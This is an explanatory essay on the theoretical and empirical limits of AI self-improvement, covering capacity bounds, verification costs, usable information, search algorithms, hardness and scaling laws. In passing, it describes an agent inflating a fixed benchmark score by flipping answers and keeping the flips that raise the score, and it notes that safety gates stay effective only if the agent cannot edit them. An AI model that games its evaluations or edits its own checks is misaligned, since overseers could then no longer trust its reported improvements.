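Polynomials of degree $k$ in one variable, for example, can separate any $k+1$ points in every possible way, so their capacity is $k+1$ and every fixed degree is learnable. An agent that may raise the degree without limit has infinite capacity. With 150 training points, degree 149 is enough to fit any labels, even random ones. An agent that judges itself by its training error would count this as a perfect result.

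In the 2025 version, Wang and colleagues limited the capacity of each class separately. The 2026 journal version limits the capacity of the union of the classes, which is the right condition. If each class contains one predictor, its capacity is zero, but an agent that can move to any of the classes after seeing the data can fit anything.

Most of the other axes depend on the same condition. A new architecture matters only through the predictors it makes available, and no new learning algorithm can restore the guarantee once capacity is infinite. The substrate is a partial exception, because a machine with a fixed number of memory states cannot learn thresholds on the whole numbers, even though the class of thresholds has a capacity of 1. Every real computer has a fixed number of memory states, but the number is so large that this limit hardly matters.

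To keep the guarantee, Wang and colleagues propose a "Two-Gate" rule. The agent fixes a family of predictors with capacity at most $K$ before it sees its validation data, and accepts only edits that stay inside it. The edit must also reduce the error on the validation data, $\widehat{R}_V$, by a clear margin:

$$\widehat{R}_V(h_{\text{new}}) \le \widehat{R}_V(h_{\text{old}}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau)$$

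Here $\varepsilon_V$ is the largest likely gap between the measured and true error of any predictor in the family. It counts twice because the old and new measurements could both be off by that much. With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least $\tau$, so, as with any capped score, the agent can accept only a limited number of edits.

Improvement need not stop at the cap, because the cap can rise as data accumulates. Wang and colleagues suggest making $K$ proportional to the square root of the number of training examples. This gives the agent a richer family to choose from, but their bound on the extra error then falls only with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes 16 times as many.

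The 2025 version also reports two small simulations, which the journal version omits. In one, an agent raised the degree of a polynomial model step by step, up to 30, using 150 training and 60 validation examples. Its final test error was 0.409 when it accepted any increase in degree that did not raise its training error, and 0.350 when it followed the Two-Gate rule. In the other simulation, stopping training early kept the gap between training and test loss small.

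The polynomial result is weak evidence for the capacity cap. The cap was 31, so if Wang and colleagues counted capacity as degree plus one, the cap excluded none of the polynomials, and the validation test must explain the result. They also set the constant in $\varepsilon_V$ to 0.1. With a constant of 1, the required margin on 60 validation examples would exceed 100 percentage points, and no edit could pass.

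Wang and colleagues anticipate the more general objection that neural networks often predict well despite having far more capacity than training examples. For common networks with $W$ weights, an upper bound on capacity grows as $W \ln W$, which is about 20 billion for a billion weights. At that capacity, guaranteeing a result within one percentage point of the best predictor would take some 200 trillion examples, ignoring constants. Losing the guarantee therefore doesn't mean that the agent will predict badly. Wang and colleagues reply that the risk compounds over hundreds of edits, which is possible, but a simulation with at most 30 increases in degree does little to establish it.

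Their assumptions are also strong. Examples must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, which rules out an agent that selects its own data unless it corrects for the selection. They analyse one axis at a time and count examples but not computing time. The gates must also stay in place, which the journal version makes explicit by requiring that either the agent cannot edit them or every edit preserves the cap.

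### What it costs to check an improvement

An agent that has really improved still needs data to find that out. Suppose the old version passes about 50% of tasks, and the agent runs the old and new versions on separate random samples of $n$ tasks each. The difference between the two pass rates has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain $\Delta$ at the 5% significance level, $\Delta$ has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance and 0.84 for the power). This gives

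$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.5}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{3.9}{\Delta^2}$$

| True gain in pass rate | Tasks per version |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 400 |
| 5 points | about 1,600 |
| 2 points | about 10,000 |
| 1 point | about 40,000 |

At a dollar a task, testing both versions costs about $800 to check a 10-point gain and about $80,000 to check a 1-point gain. If an agent's gains halve from one edit to the next, each gain costs four times as much to confirm as the one before, even if new edits remain cheap to propose.

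*The Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* re-evaluates agents that improve by storing memories. According to a summary of the paper, earlier work had never compared the reported gains with the noise in the evaluations. The gains shrank when runs were repeated and when the task order was shuffled. Much of the apparent improvement had depended on the default task order, which acted as a kind of curriculum.

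Running both versions on the same tasks can greatly reduce the number of tasks needed, because only tasks where their results differ help show which is better. If they disagree on a fraction $q$ of the tasks, detecting a gain of $\Delta$ takes about $7.8q/\Delta^2$ tasks. With disagreement on 10% of tasks, a 1-point gain takes about 7,800 tasks instead of 40,000. This reduction requires fairly repeatable runs. If each version has a 50% chance of passing any given task, two identical versions will disagree on half of them, and using the same tasks for both doesn't reduce the number needed.

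A self-improving agent that compares many edits on the same tasks also tends to overestimate the best one. Suppose it tests 100 edits on the same 400 tasks, and none of them changes its true pass rate of 50%. Each measured rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the edit with the highest measured rate will look about 6 points better than it is.

Scores on a fixed set of questions become a less reliable measure of improvement when an agent bases each edit on earlier scores. Given 400 yes-or-no questions, an agent could flip one answer at a time and keep the flip whenever its score rose. After trying all 400 flips, it would have a perfect score but would have learned nothing about any other question.

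The simplest remedy is fresh data. The agent can screen all 100 edits on the old tasks and then test only the highest-scoring one on new tasks, which takes far less new data than collecting a new set for every edit. That final test still requires the amount of data shown in the table.

The Two-Gate rule allows an agent to reuse one validation set indefinitely if it fixed the family of predictors and the thresholds beforehand, because $\varepsilon_V$ covers every predictor in the family at once. However, the set must be much larger. With a capacity of 31, a 5% risk of failure and a constant of 1, reducing $2\varepsilon_V$ to one percentage point takes about 1.4 million examples.

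However, better statistical tests don't improve the edits being tested. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, which develops tests that remain valid no matter when the agent checks the results, notes that a gate can only select among behaviours that the frozen model already produces. If the model fails a task the same way every time, the gate has no better behaviour to select.

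## What can more computation add when no new data arrives?

An agent that gets no new data can still compute with the data it has. One objection is that this cannot teach it anything, because of a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Suppose the agent wants to know $Y$ and has data $X$. For any function $t$ that it applies to the data,

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the average number of bits of uncertainty about $Y$ that knowing $X$ removes. The examples an agent generates from its data contain no more information about $Y$ than the data did.

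A similar argument concerns the agent's program. The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of a program is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. If agent $A$ runs for $t$ steps without outside input and produces a successor $B$, then "run $A$ for $t$ steps" describes $B$ completely, so

$$K(B) \le K(A) + K(t) + c$$

where $c$ is a small constant. Even for $10^{30}$ steps, writing down $t$ takes little more than 100 bits. However long $A$ works, $B$ is hardly more complex than $A$, and it is tempting to conclude that it can hardly be more intelligent.

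Both inequalities are correct, but *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the conclusions drawn from them assume unlimited computing time. An observer with unlimited time has already worked out everything its data imply, so more processing adds nothing. The paper's example is AlphaZero, which learned superhuman chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. AlphaZero plays far better after a million games than after one, yet by Kolmogorov's measure the two versions differ by only about 20 bits, the length of the number "one million" in binary.

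A bounded agent could make many inferences that it hasn't made. For example, it can know the axioms of arithmetic without knowing all the theorems they imply. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude found a proof of that conjecture about prime numbers, and that the community around Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified it. If the report is right, the result already followed from axioms that mathematicians had long accepted, and only the work of finding the proof was missing.

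### Information that an agent can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the agent's limits into account. They start from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the agent is able to use, and define the usable information in $X$ about $Y$ as

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

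$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest average log-loss a predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach without the data, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest it can reach with the data. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

Their main example is encryption. Suppose an intercepted message orders either an attack or a retreat, with equal probability, and $\mathcal{V}$ contains predictors that can read ordinary language but can't break codes. Their uncertainty about the order is one bit with or without the encrypted text, so the usable information is zero. Decryption reduces the uncertainty to zero, which makes the usable information one bit. The mutual information was already one bit before decryption, since an observer with unlimited time could have broken the code.

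Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to test datasets, gives a better description, which is that processing creates no new information but can make existing information more usable. The inequality still holds for mutual information, but it fails for usable information because the decryption happens outside $\mathcal{V}$. Decrypting the message would add no usable information if the predictors could already break the code.

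An agent can estimate usable information from examples. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate's error typically shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of examples, if the set of predictors $\mathcal{V}$ has limited capacity.

### What no amount of thought can supply

If someone tosses a fair coin behind a closed door, an agent outside can't get its expected log loss on the result below 0.693 nats without new information about the toss, even if it thinks for a thousand years or builds a far more capable successor to think for it.

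Tosses from a computer's pseudorandom generator can look just like those of a fair coin, but the generator computes them all from a short secret number, the seed. If the seed has 20 bits, there are about a million possible seeds. An agent that has watched 40 tosses can try every seed, will almost certainly find only one that fits, and can then predict all the later tosses. The extra computation lowers its loss from 0.693 to zero. If the seed has 128 bits, trying every seed at a billion a second would take about $10^{22}$ years. Unless the generator has a flaw that allows a shortcut, the agent's loss will in practice stay at 0.693, as it would for a fair coin.

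Measurement errors also limit how much more computation can improve weather forecasts. Sotala quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that beyond some time horizon more computing power does not help. If the errors double every day, an agent needs initial measurements about a thousand times more precise to forecast ten days further ahead with the same accuracy, and it can't calculate those from the old measurements.

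### How much structure an agent can learn

Usable information depends on having a particular $Y$ to predict. Finzi and colleagues wanted to measure how much an agent can learn from a dataset in general. They consider every program $P$ that assigns probabilities to possible datasets within a time limit $T$, and choose the one that minimizes

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

$|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to write down the data with the program's help. For the best program, $|P|$ is called the *epiplexity* of the data, and the other term is called its *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures the structure that an agent with that much time can find, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it.

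A string that repeats 01 has little time-bounded entropy and little epiplexity. Fair coin tosses have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program ("every toss is 50-50") predicts them as well as any other program. A pseudorandom generator that stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits produces data with a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits. But if the generator is secure, the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and the epiplexity is still tiny, so the computation has added a lot of apparent randomness but almost nothing to learn. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

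Searching through all programs is infeasible, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method takes the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls a long way over a long time, the model has absorbed a lot of structure. A stricter method typically gives estimates several times smaller, but the two methods mostly agree on which datasets have more epiplexity.

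One experiment tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Language models saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, which produces a regular pattern, the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and the measured epiplexity was high.

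The three programs that generated this data were almost identical and used the same amount of computation. What an agent can learn from data it generates itself therefore depends heavily on which process it runs, and running the wrong process for longer does not help.

In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues hid some of the starting cells and had a model predict the result of four steps of rule 30. The compute needed to reach the best possible loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. They think the model was in effect testing every combination of values for the hidden cells and eliminating those that did not fit. If so, each additional hidden cell doubles the work. The inference is always possible in principle, but it soon requires more compute than an agent has.

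An agent can also learn more from data by rearranging it. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the final position before the moves. Both formats contain the same information, but the second is harder to predict because the model has to infer how the game could have reached that position. The second format also had higher epiplexity, although this difference disappeared with small compute budgets. After further training on chess puzzles, the two kinds of model did equally well. The models trained with the position first were clearly more accurate at judging how far ahead one side was.

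These gains have a limit if the dataset is fixed. For data whose loss follows the usual scaling laws, Finzi and colleagues calculate how much structure a model could extract with unlimited compute. This limit is proportional to $D^{1-\beta}$, where $D$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the exponent with which loss falls as data grows. With $\beta = 0.3$, doubling the data raises the limit by 62%. The formula extrapolates from fitted curves, and it does not cover an agent that uses its compute to generate more data.

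More computing time can even make knowledge unnecessary. With small budgets, the best models for rule 54 predicted the final row directly, by learning how recurring patterns move and collide. Beyond a certain budget, a model with a much simpler program suddenly did better by working through the steps one at a time. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be uncommon with natural data, where more compute usually uncovers more structure. Epiplexity also doesn't measure whether that structure is useful. A model could learn a great deal from a dataset without any of it helping with the task.

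### When to stop thinking

An agent that could always learn something by thinking longer has to decide when to stop. The AI researcher Eric Horvitz began studying this problem in the late 1980s. Much of the later work concerns *anytime algorithms*, which can be interrupted at any point to give an answer and improve that answer if they have more time. For example, a route planner can start with any valid route and look for shorter ones. Shlomo Zilberstein, who developed methods for combining such algorithms in the 1990s, described each one with a performance profile, a curve of expected quality against computing time. He listed diminishing returns among the properties that make an anytime algorithm useful, because stopping it early then loses little quality.

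If the agent knows this curve, it should stop when the expected value of further computation falls below its cost. Suppose that planning for $t$ seconds is expected to save a delivery company $100(1 - e^{-t/10})$ dollars, and that each second of delay costs it one dollar. The expected saving grows by $10e^{-t/10}$ dollars a second, which is more than a dollar until $t$ reaches 23. At that point the expected saving is \$90, or \$67 after paying for the delay. Planning for another minute would save most of the remaining \$10 but cost \$60.

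The table gives the results if the agent rewrites its planner to run faster.

| Speed | Time spent planning | Saving | Saving minus cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 23.0 seconds | \$90.00 | \$67.00 |
| 2× | 15.0 seconds | \$95.00 | \$80.00 |
| 4× | 9.2 seconds | \$97.50 | \$88.30 |
| 8× | 5.5 seconds | \$98.80 | \$93.30 |

The three doublings are worth about \$13, \$8 and \$5, so an agent that keeps making itself faster gains less each time on a single task. It also finishes about four times as many plans an hour at the highest speed as at the lowest, which may matter more if there are many deliveries to plan.

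Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who applied this kind of reasoning to search programs around 1990, pointed out that a computation has value only if it can change what the agent does. Suppose an agent must choose between two edits to its own code. Edit A is worth 5 points. Edit B is equally likely to be worth 8 or 0, an average of 4, so the agent would choose A. If a test could reveal B's value first, the agent would choose B half the time and A the other half, for an average of 6.5. The test is therefore worth 1.5 points, and the agent should run it if the compute it uses is worth less than that. If B could only be worth 3.5 or 4.5, the agent would choose A either way and the test would be worthless.

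The rule is much harder to follow when the agent doesn't know the curve. Calculating the value of a computation also takes time, so practical systems use rough estimates and usually look only one step ahead. Looking only one step ahead can make them stop too early. For example, if an option is the better choice only when it passes two tests, running one test can't change the agent's decision, so the agent may run neither, even when running both would be worthwhile.

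Searching for a proof is an extreme case, since a proof may have no value until it is complete. An agent that judged the search by its recent progress would give up on most of the hard theorems it could have proved.

### The fastest possible algorithms

The agent might use its computing time to find an algorithm that uses that time better. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a way to do this for any problem whose solutions are easy to check. His method runs every possible program at once, halving a program's share of the time for each extra bit of its length. If some program of $\ell$ bits solves the problem in time $\tau$, Levin's search solves it in roughly $2^{\ell}\tau$, including the time for checking.

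The factor $2^\ell$ does not depend on the size of the problem, so in theory Levin's search is as fast as the best program, up to a constant factor. In practice the constant is so large that the search needs about 38 billion years to find an 80-bit program (ten characters of text) that runs in a microsecond.

An agent can shorten the search by reusing what it found earlier. If a library of useful routines lets it write the same program in 40 bits, the search takes 13 days. Each bit saved halves the time. But the library helps only with problems that resemble the earlier ones, and each extra bit that a harder problem requires doubles the time.

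Marcus Hutter extended the idea in 2002 to every well-defined problem, including those whose solutions are hard to check. His algorithm spends part of its time searching through proofs, looking for one that some program solves the problem correctly within a stated time. It spends another part calculating those time limits, and the rest running the program with the best limit so far. On an input $x$, it takes at most

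$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

for any program $p$ that provably solves the problem within time $t_p(x)$. The middle term covers the calculation of the time limit, and $c_p$ covers the search for the proof.

For large enough inputs, and if the time limit is quick to calculate, Hutter's algorithm is therefore only about five times slower than any program that an agent could prove correct and fast. But $c_p$ grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For a 1,000-bit proof, it is at least on the order of $10^{300}$ steps, so nobody runs the algorithm. For an agent with limited compute, the gains that matter come from reducing the constants that this kind of theory leaves out.

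Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asks whether a short program could be a very powerful predictor. He counts a predictor as having learned a sequence of zeros and ones if, from some point on, it predicts every digit correctly. He proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to $n$ must itself have complexity of at least about $n$.

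The proof constructs a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong, using a program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each predicted digit. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so every predictor fails on some sequence about as complex as itself. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a high complexity must therefore be highly complex. Legg extends the result to measures of complexity that take computing time into account, so faster hardware does not remove the limit.

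Combined with the earlier inequality for $K(B)$, this limits what an isolated agent's successors can learn. The agent cannot make a successor much more complex than itself, so no successor can learn *every* sequence up to a certain level of complexity. For an agent whose shortest description takes a gigabyte, that level is about eight billion bits. The sequence that an agent is certain to fail on comes from an adversary with a complete copy of the agent, and most data does not arise this way. Legg also shows that a simple predictor can learn some sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a predictor that always predicts zero will eventually be right about any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complex its beginning.

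The theorem also limits how a self-improving agent can check its successors. A proof that a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ would also prove that the predictor's own complexity is at least about $n$. But a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's implies that no formal system can prove such a statement above a fixed limit, which Finzi and colleagues say is often no more than a few thousand bits. Legg concludes that mathematics has limited power to analyse strong predictors. A self-improving agent may still be able to prove that an edit preserves a particular behaviour, but it cannot prove that its successor is a powerful predictor in this general sense and would have to rely on tests instead.

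### Does computational hardness block self-improvement?

Levin's and Hutter's methods are slow because they search blindly, but some problems may be hard for every method. The computer scientist Drew McDermott and others have raised this as an objection to an intelligence explosion. Many planning and reasoning tasks belong to classes, such as the NP-hard problems, for which every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. If solving a problem of size $n$ takes $2^n$ steps, an agent with a thousand times the compute can increase $n$ by only about ten.

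The writer Ramez Naam applied this to the design of AI. He calculated that if the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

That figure doesn't fit his premise. It comes from using the square root of 2, or 1.41, as the successor's level, which is about 70% of 2. But by that rule, a team at level 1 could only have built an AI at level 1. If the team built an AI at level 2, it must have done four units of work, since 2 is the square root of 4. An AI at level 2 would do eight units in the same time and reach level 2.83, which is 41% above its own level. The next generations would reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the series would never pass 4.

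Naam's broader conclusion still holds, because improvement does level off in this model. The essayist Gwern Branwen objects in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that it levels off only because the resources are fixed. If each generation also had twice the hardware of the one before, the levels would be 2, 4, 8 and 16. Access to that hardware depends on the agent's surroundings, as Benthall argued, so complexity theory can't determine whether the agent will get it.

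In response to the hardness argument, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that an agent may still find good approximate solutions to typical cases of a problem that is hard in the worst case. Branwen's essay illustrates this with the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. The problem is NP-hard, and even 20 cities have about 60 quadrillion possible tours. Yet researchers have solved instances with up to 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had found a tour of 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

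Protein folding, which Naam cited as an exponentially hard problem, later turned out the same way. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately without simulating the physics exactly. This shows that an exponential worst case need not prevent useful answers, although AlphaFold 2 relied on a large body of known structures as well as computation.

Branwen also argues that better code and specialized chips can bring speedups of several orders of magnitude, enough to make the problems an agent can solve two or ten times as large. This works when the compute required grows moderately with problem size. If it grows with the square of the size, a thousandfold speedup allows problems about 32 times as large. If it doubles with every unit of size, going from size 50 to 100 takes about $10^{15}$ times the compute. The reply about approximation is much stronger, but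 returns still diminish. As Branwen notes, the last fraction of a percentage point can take enormous amounts of computation.

The reply about typical cases does not work for every problem. Cryptographers choose problems that are hard for almost every key, and an approximately correct key is useless. If designing better learning algorithms were like breaking codes, an agent could search for a very long time and find nothing. The history of the field suggests that it is more like planning a tour, where partial progress is worth something. *From AGI to ASI* attributes most of the gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs. But that history comes mostly from human researchers who had plenty of new experiments to learn from, so it is weaker evidence about an agent that has only its own computing time.

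The hardness results are less certain than they may appear, because most depend on unproved assumptions. One is the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed around 1999. It holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of setting true-or-false variables to satisfy a set of simple conditions. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its models had disproved the hypothesis. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organize an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis.

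The claims still need confirmation. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the version of OpenAI's proof checked in Lean gives a slightly weaker bound than the published paper, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that Anthropic's paper acknowledges using AI models rather than a mechanical check to compare its Lean proof with the printed one. A month after the announcements, Novaknown had found no human expert who had confirmed either proof.

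If the proofs hold, AI systems will have found a better algorithm for 3-SAT, a famous problem, mainly by reasoning about what mathematicians already knew. 3-SAT would still be hard, since the algorithm's running time grows faster than any polynomial. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that the algorithm has very limited practical effect for now because it needs so much hardware.

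## What do measured learning curves say about the price of accuracy?

The constants that theory leaves out must be measured. Researchers train a series of models with increasing amounts of compute or data, record each model's loss on text it has not seen, and fit a curve to the results. The exponent of that curve determines how much more compute or data the next improvement requires.

### The exponents for pretraining

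In the best-known early fit, from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), total loss falls with compute $C$ as $C^{-0.050}$, with no floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) surveys the fits published since then. Nearly all the fits without a floor give about the same exponent, and those from 2025 lie between 0.048 and 0.056.

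Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) added a floor. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla, they fitted

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's weights), $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the floor $E$ came out at 1.69. The second term is large if the model is too small, and the third if it has too little data. Training takes roughly $6ND$ operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against data. Kaplan's group had advised putting most of any extra compute into size. With 100 times the compute, their rule gives a model 29 times as large and 3.5 times the data. Hoffmann's group found that both should grow tenfold.

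With that split, the loss above the floor falls as $C^{-0.154}$. This exponent is about three times Kaplan's, but the two describe different quantities. Fitting Hoffmann's data with a formula that has no floor also gives about 0.05. The table compares the two conventions. It includes the curve for OpenAI's GPT-4, which Ferbach and colleagues read off a published graph, and a fit from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025).

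| Fit | Exponent without a floor | Exponent above a floor | Compute for a 10% cut above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | about 0.05 | 0.154 | 2.0 times |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 0.067 | 0.120 | 2.4 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | – | 0.093 | 3.1 times |
| Ferbach and colleagues, 2026 | 0.048 | 0.074 | 4.2 times |

By these fits, an exponent of 0.05 is too pessimistic for the *reducible* loss. Halving that loss would take a million times the compute with an exponent of 0.05, but only about 90 times with an exponent of 0.154.

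A steeper exponent tends to come with a higher floor, though, so it is less encouraging than it looks. Ferbach and colleagues trained models of 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters on web text and fitted the same results in several ways. The exponent was 0.048 when they held the floor close to zero and 0.074 when they let it rise to 1.05. They got the closest fit by adding two power laws, one with an exponent of 0.21 that matters mainly for small runs and one with an exponent of 0.03 that dominates for large ones.

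At the scale of the largest runs, the losses predicted by the three formulas agree to within about 0.03. With a thousand times more compute, they predict losses of about 1.79, 1.92 and 2.00. So the formula with an exponent of 0.048 predicts more improvement than the one with 0.074. If the double power law is right, even a fixed proportional cut in loss takes more compute as models grow.

Extrapolation can still work well. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal codebase from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The floor on loss remains very uncertain. Fitted values in these papers range from 0.1 to 1.9. Differences in text and tokenization may explain some of the spread, but Ferbach's group got both 0.1 and 1.05 from the same runs.

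### Why power laws?

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed that a model learns many separate patterns, starting with the most common ones. Suppose the $k$-th most common pattern occurs with a frequency proportional to $1/k^2$, and every mistake adds the same amount to the loss. Once the model knows the $n$ most common patterns, the remaining loss is roughly proportional to $1/n$. To halve that loss, the model has to learn twice as many patterns. The rarest of these occurs a quarter as often as the rarest one it already knew, so the model needs four times the data.

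The exponent depends on how long the tail of rare patterns is. If the frequency of the $k$th most common pattern falls as $1/k^{1.05}$, halving the loss takes about two million times as much data. In that case, most of the model's remaining errors are on patterns it will hardly ever see.

Another, geometric explanation is that examples become sparser as the number of variables grows, the effect behind the rates Stone derived in 1982. A network that interpolates between its examples should therefore improve more slowly if the examples can differ in more ways.

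Power laws can arise without anything peculiar to language. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports them for models that predict random walks, which are paths from node to node on a graph. These paths contain no grammar or facts, yet the power-law fits were nearly as good as those for natural language, and in some cases better.

If most examples show common patterns, an agent might beat the power law by skipping examples of patterns it has already learned. Gundlach and colleagues cite 2022 work by Sorscher and others, who found that the right rule for discarding examples can make loss fall exponentially. So far the practical gains have been smaller. In one large comparison that Gundlach and colleagues describe, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in compute efficiency, although the best new one was ten times as efficient.

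Predictions improve along a similar curve as a model sees more of the preceding text. Ferbach and colleagues cite an estimate that uncertainty about the next token falls as $T^{-0.12}$, where $T$ is the length of that text. Doubling the length lowers the uncertainty by only 8%.

### When the data run out

These curves mostly assume that every training example is new. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put the growth of pretraining compute at fourfold a year and the growth of web text at 3%. A developer who runs short can train on the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, estimated what this is worth. If a model repeats a dataset of size $U$ another $R$ times, the effective amount of data in their formula is

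$$D' = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

with $R^*$ at about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 fresh datasets and sixteen passes are worth 10.5. No number of passes is worth more than 16.

According to Kim and colleagues, even this is too optimistic about long training. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. With standard settings, more passes and larger models both lowered the loss on new text at first, then raised it as the models overfitted. Muennighoff's group had seen this too, but left most such runs out of their fit. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) instead extends Hoffmann's formula with a term for the overfitting that occurs when a model is large relative to its data.

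Kim and colleagues got a best loss of 3.75 from the standard recipe. They then increased weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, to as much as 30 times the usual value. Larger models now always did better, and their losses approached an estimated limit of 3.43. Training several models separately and averaging their outputs lowered the loss further, and three models of 300 million parameters were enough to beat 3.43. Kim and colleagues estimate that the loss would reach 3.17 if both the number of models and their size went to infinity. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match that loss.

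That estimate extrapolates twice, first from ensembles of at most five models and then from four model sizes. The best ensemble tested, which had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times the data. The experiments are also tiny by current standards, with datasets of at most 1.6 billion tokens.

Over that range, the loss fell with data at about the same rate under every recipe, with an exponent of 0.23 to 0.24. The better recipe therefore has the same effect as a one-off increase in data. A 5.17-fold increase removes about a third of the reducible loss, but halving what is left still takes about 19 times the data.

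The final model can keep most of the gain without requiring much compute to run. Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mix of real text and text generated by an ensemble of eight models, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. Even when a single model of the same size generated the text, the new model outperformed it.

### Reinforcement learning and its ceiling

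After pretraining, developers often continue with reinforcement learning (RL), which trains the model on its own attempts at problems after a verifier has scored them. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to measure how the results scale. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics and tested it on 1,000 problems held back from training. They fitted the pass rate with an S-shaped curve:

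$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. For $B = 2$, the model achieves 20% of its possible gain at half of $C_{\text{mid}}$, 50% at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 80% at twice that, and 94% at four times. The return on each extra GPU-hour rises until a little over half of $C_{\text{mid}}$ and then falls. Near the ceiling, every doubling of compute removes about three quarters of the remaining gap to $A$. This is much faster than in pretraining, but $A$ may be far below a perfect score.

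Khatri and colleagues first changed one part of a basic recipe at a time. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Two newer loss functions also raised it a good deal. So did dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time, although the paper's abstract lists such choices among those that mainly affect speed. Larger batches and longer reasoning (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A more efficient way of running answer generation and weight updates in parallel mostly affected speed, and changing how the recipe normalized rewards had little effect on the ceiling or speed.

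They then combined the best choices and reversed them one at a time. This time, most versions reached about the same ceiling, within a margin of error of 0.02, and differed mainly in speed. Several of the fixes may have corrected the same instability, so any one of them could be dropped once the others were in place. If a self-improving agent finds two changes that each raise the ceiling by 0.09 on their own, it cannot count on gaining 0.18 by combining them.

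Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears only at compute budgets far beyond those of most RL runs. Before then, a formula in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points fits about as well. Both formulas predicted results reliably in mathematics for up to twice the compute, but less reliably in coding and planning. A short run therefore gives little information about where the ceiling is.

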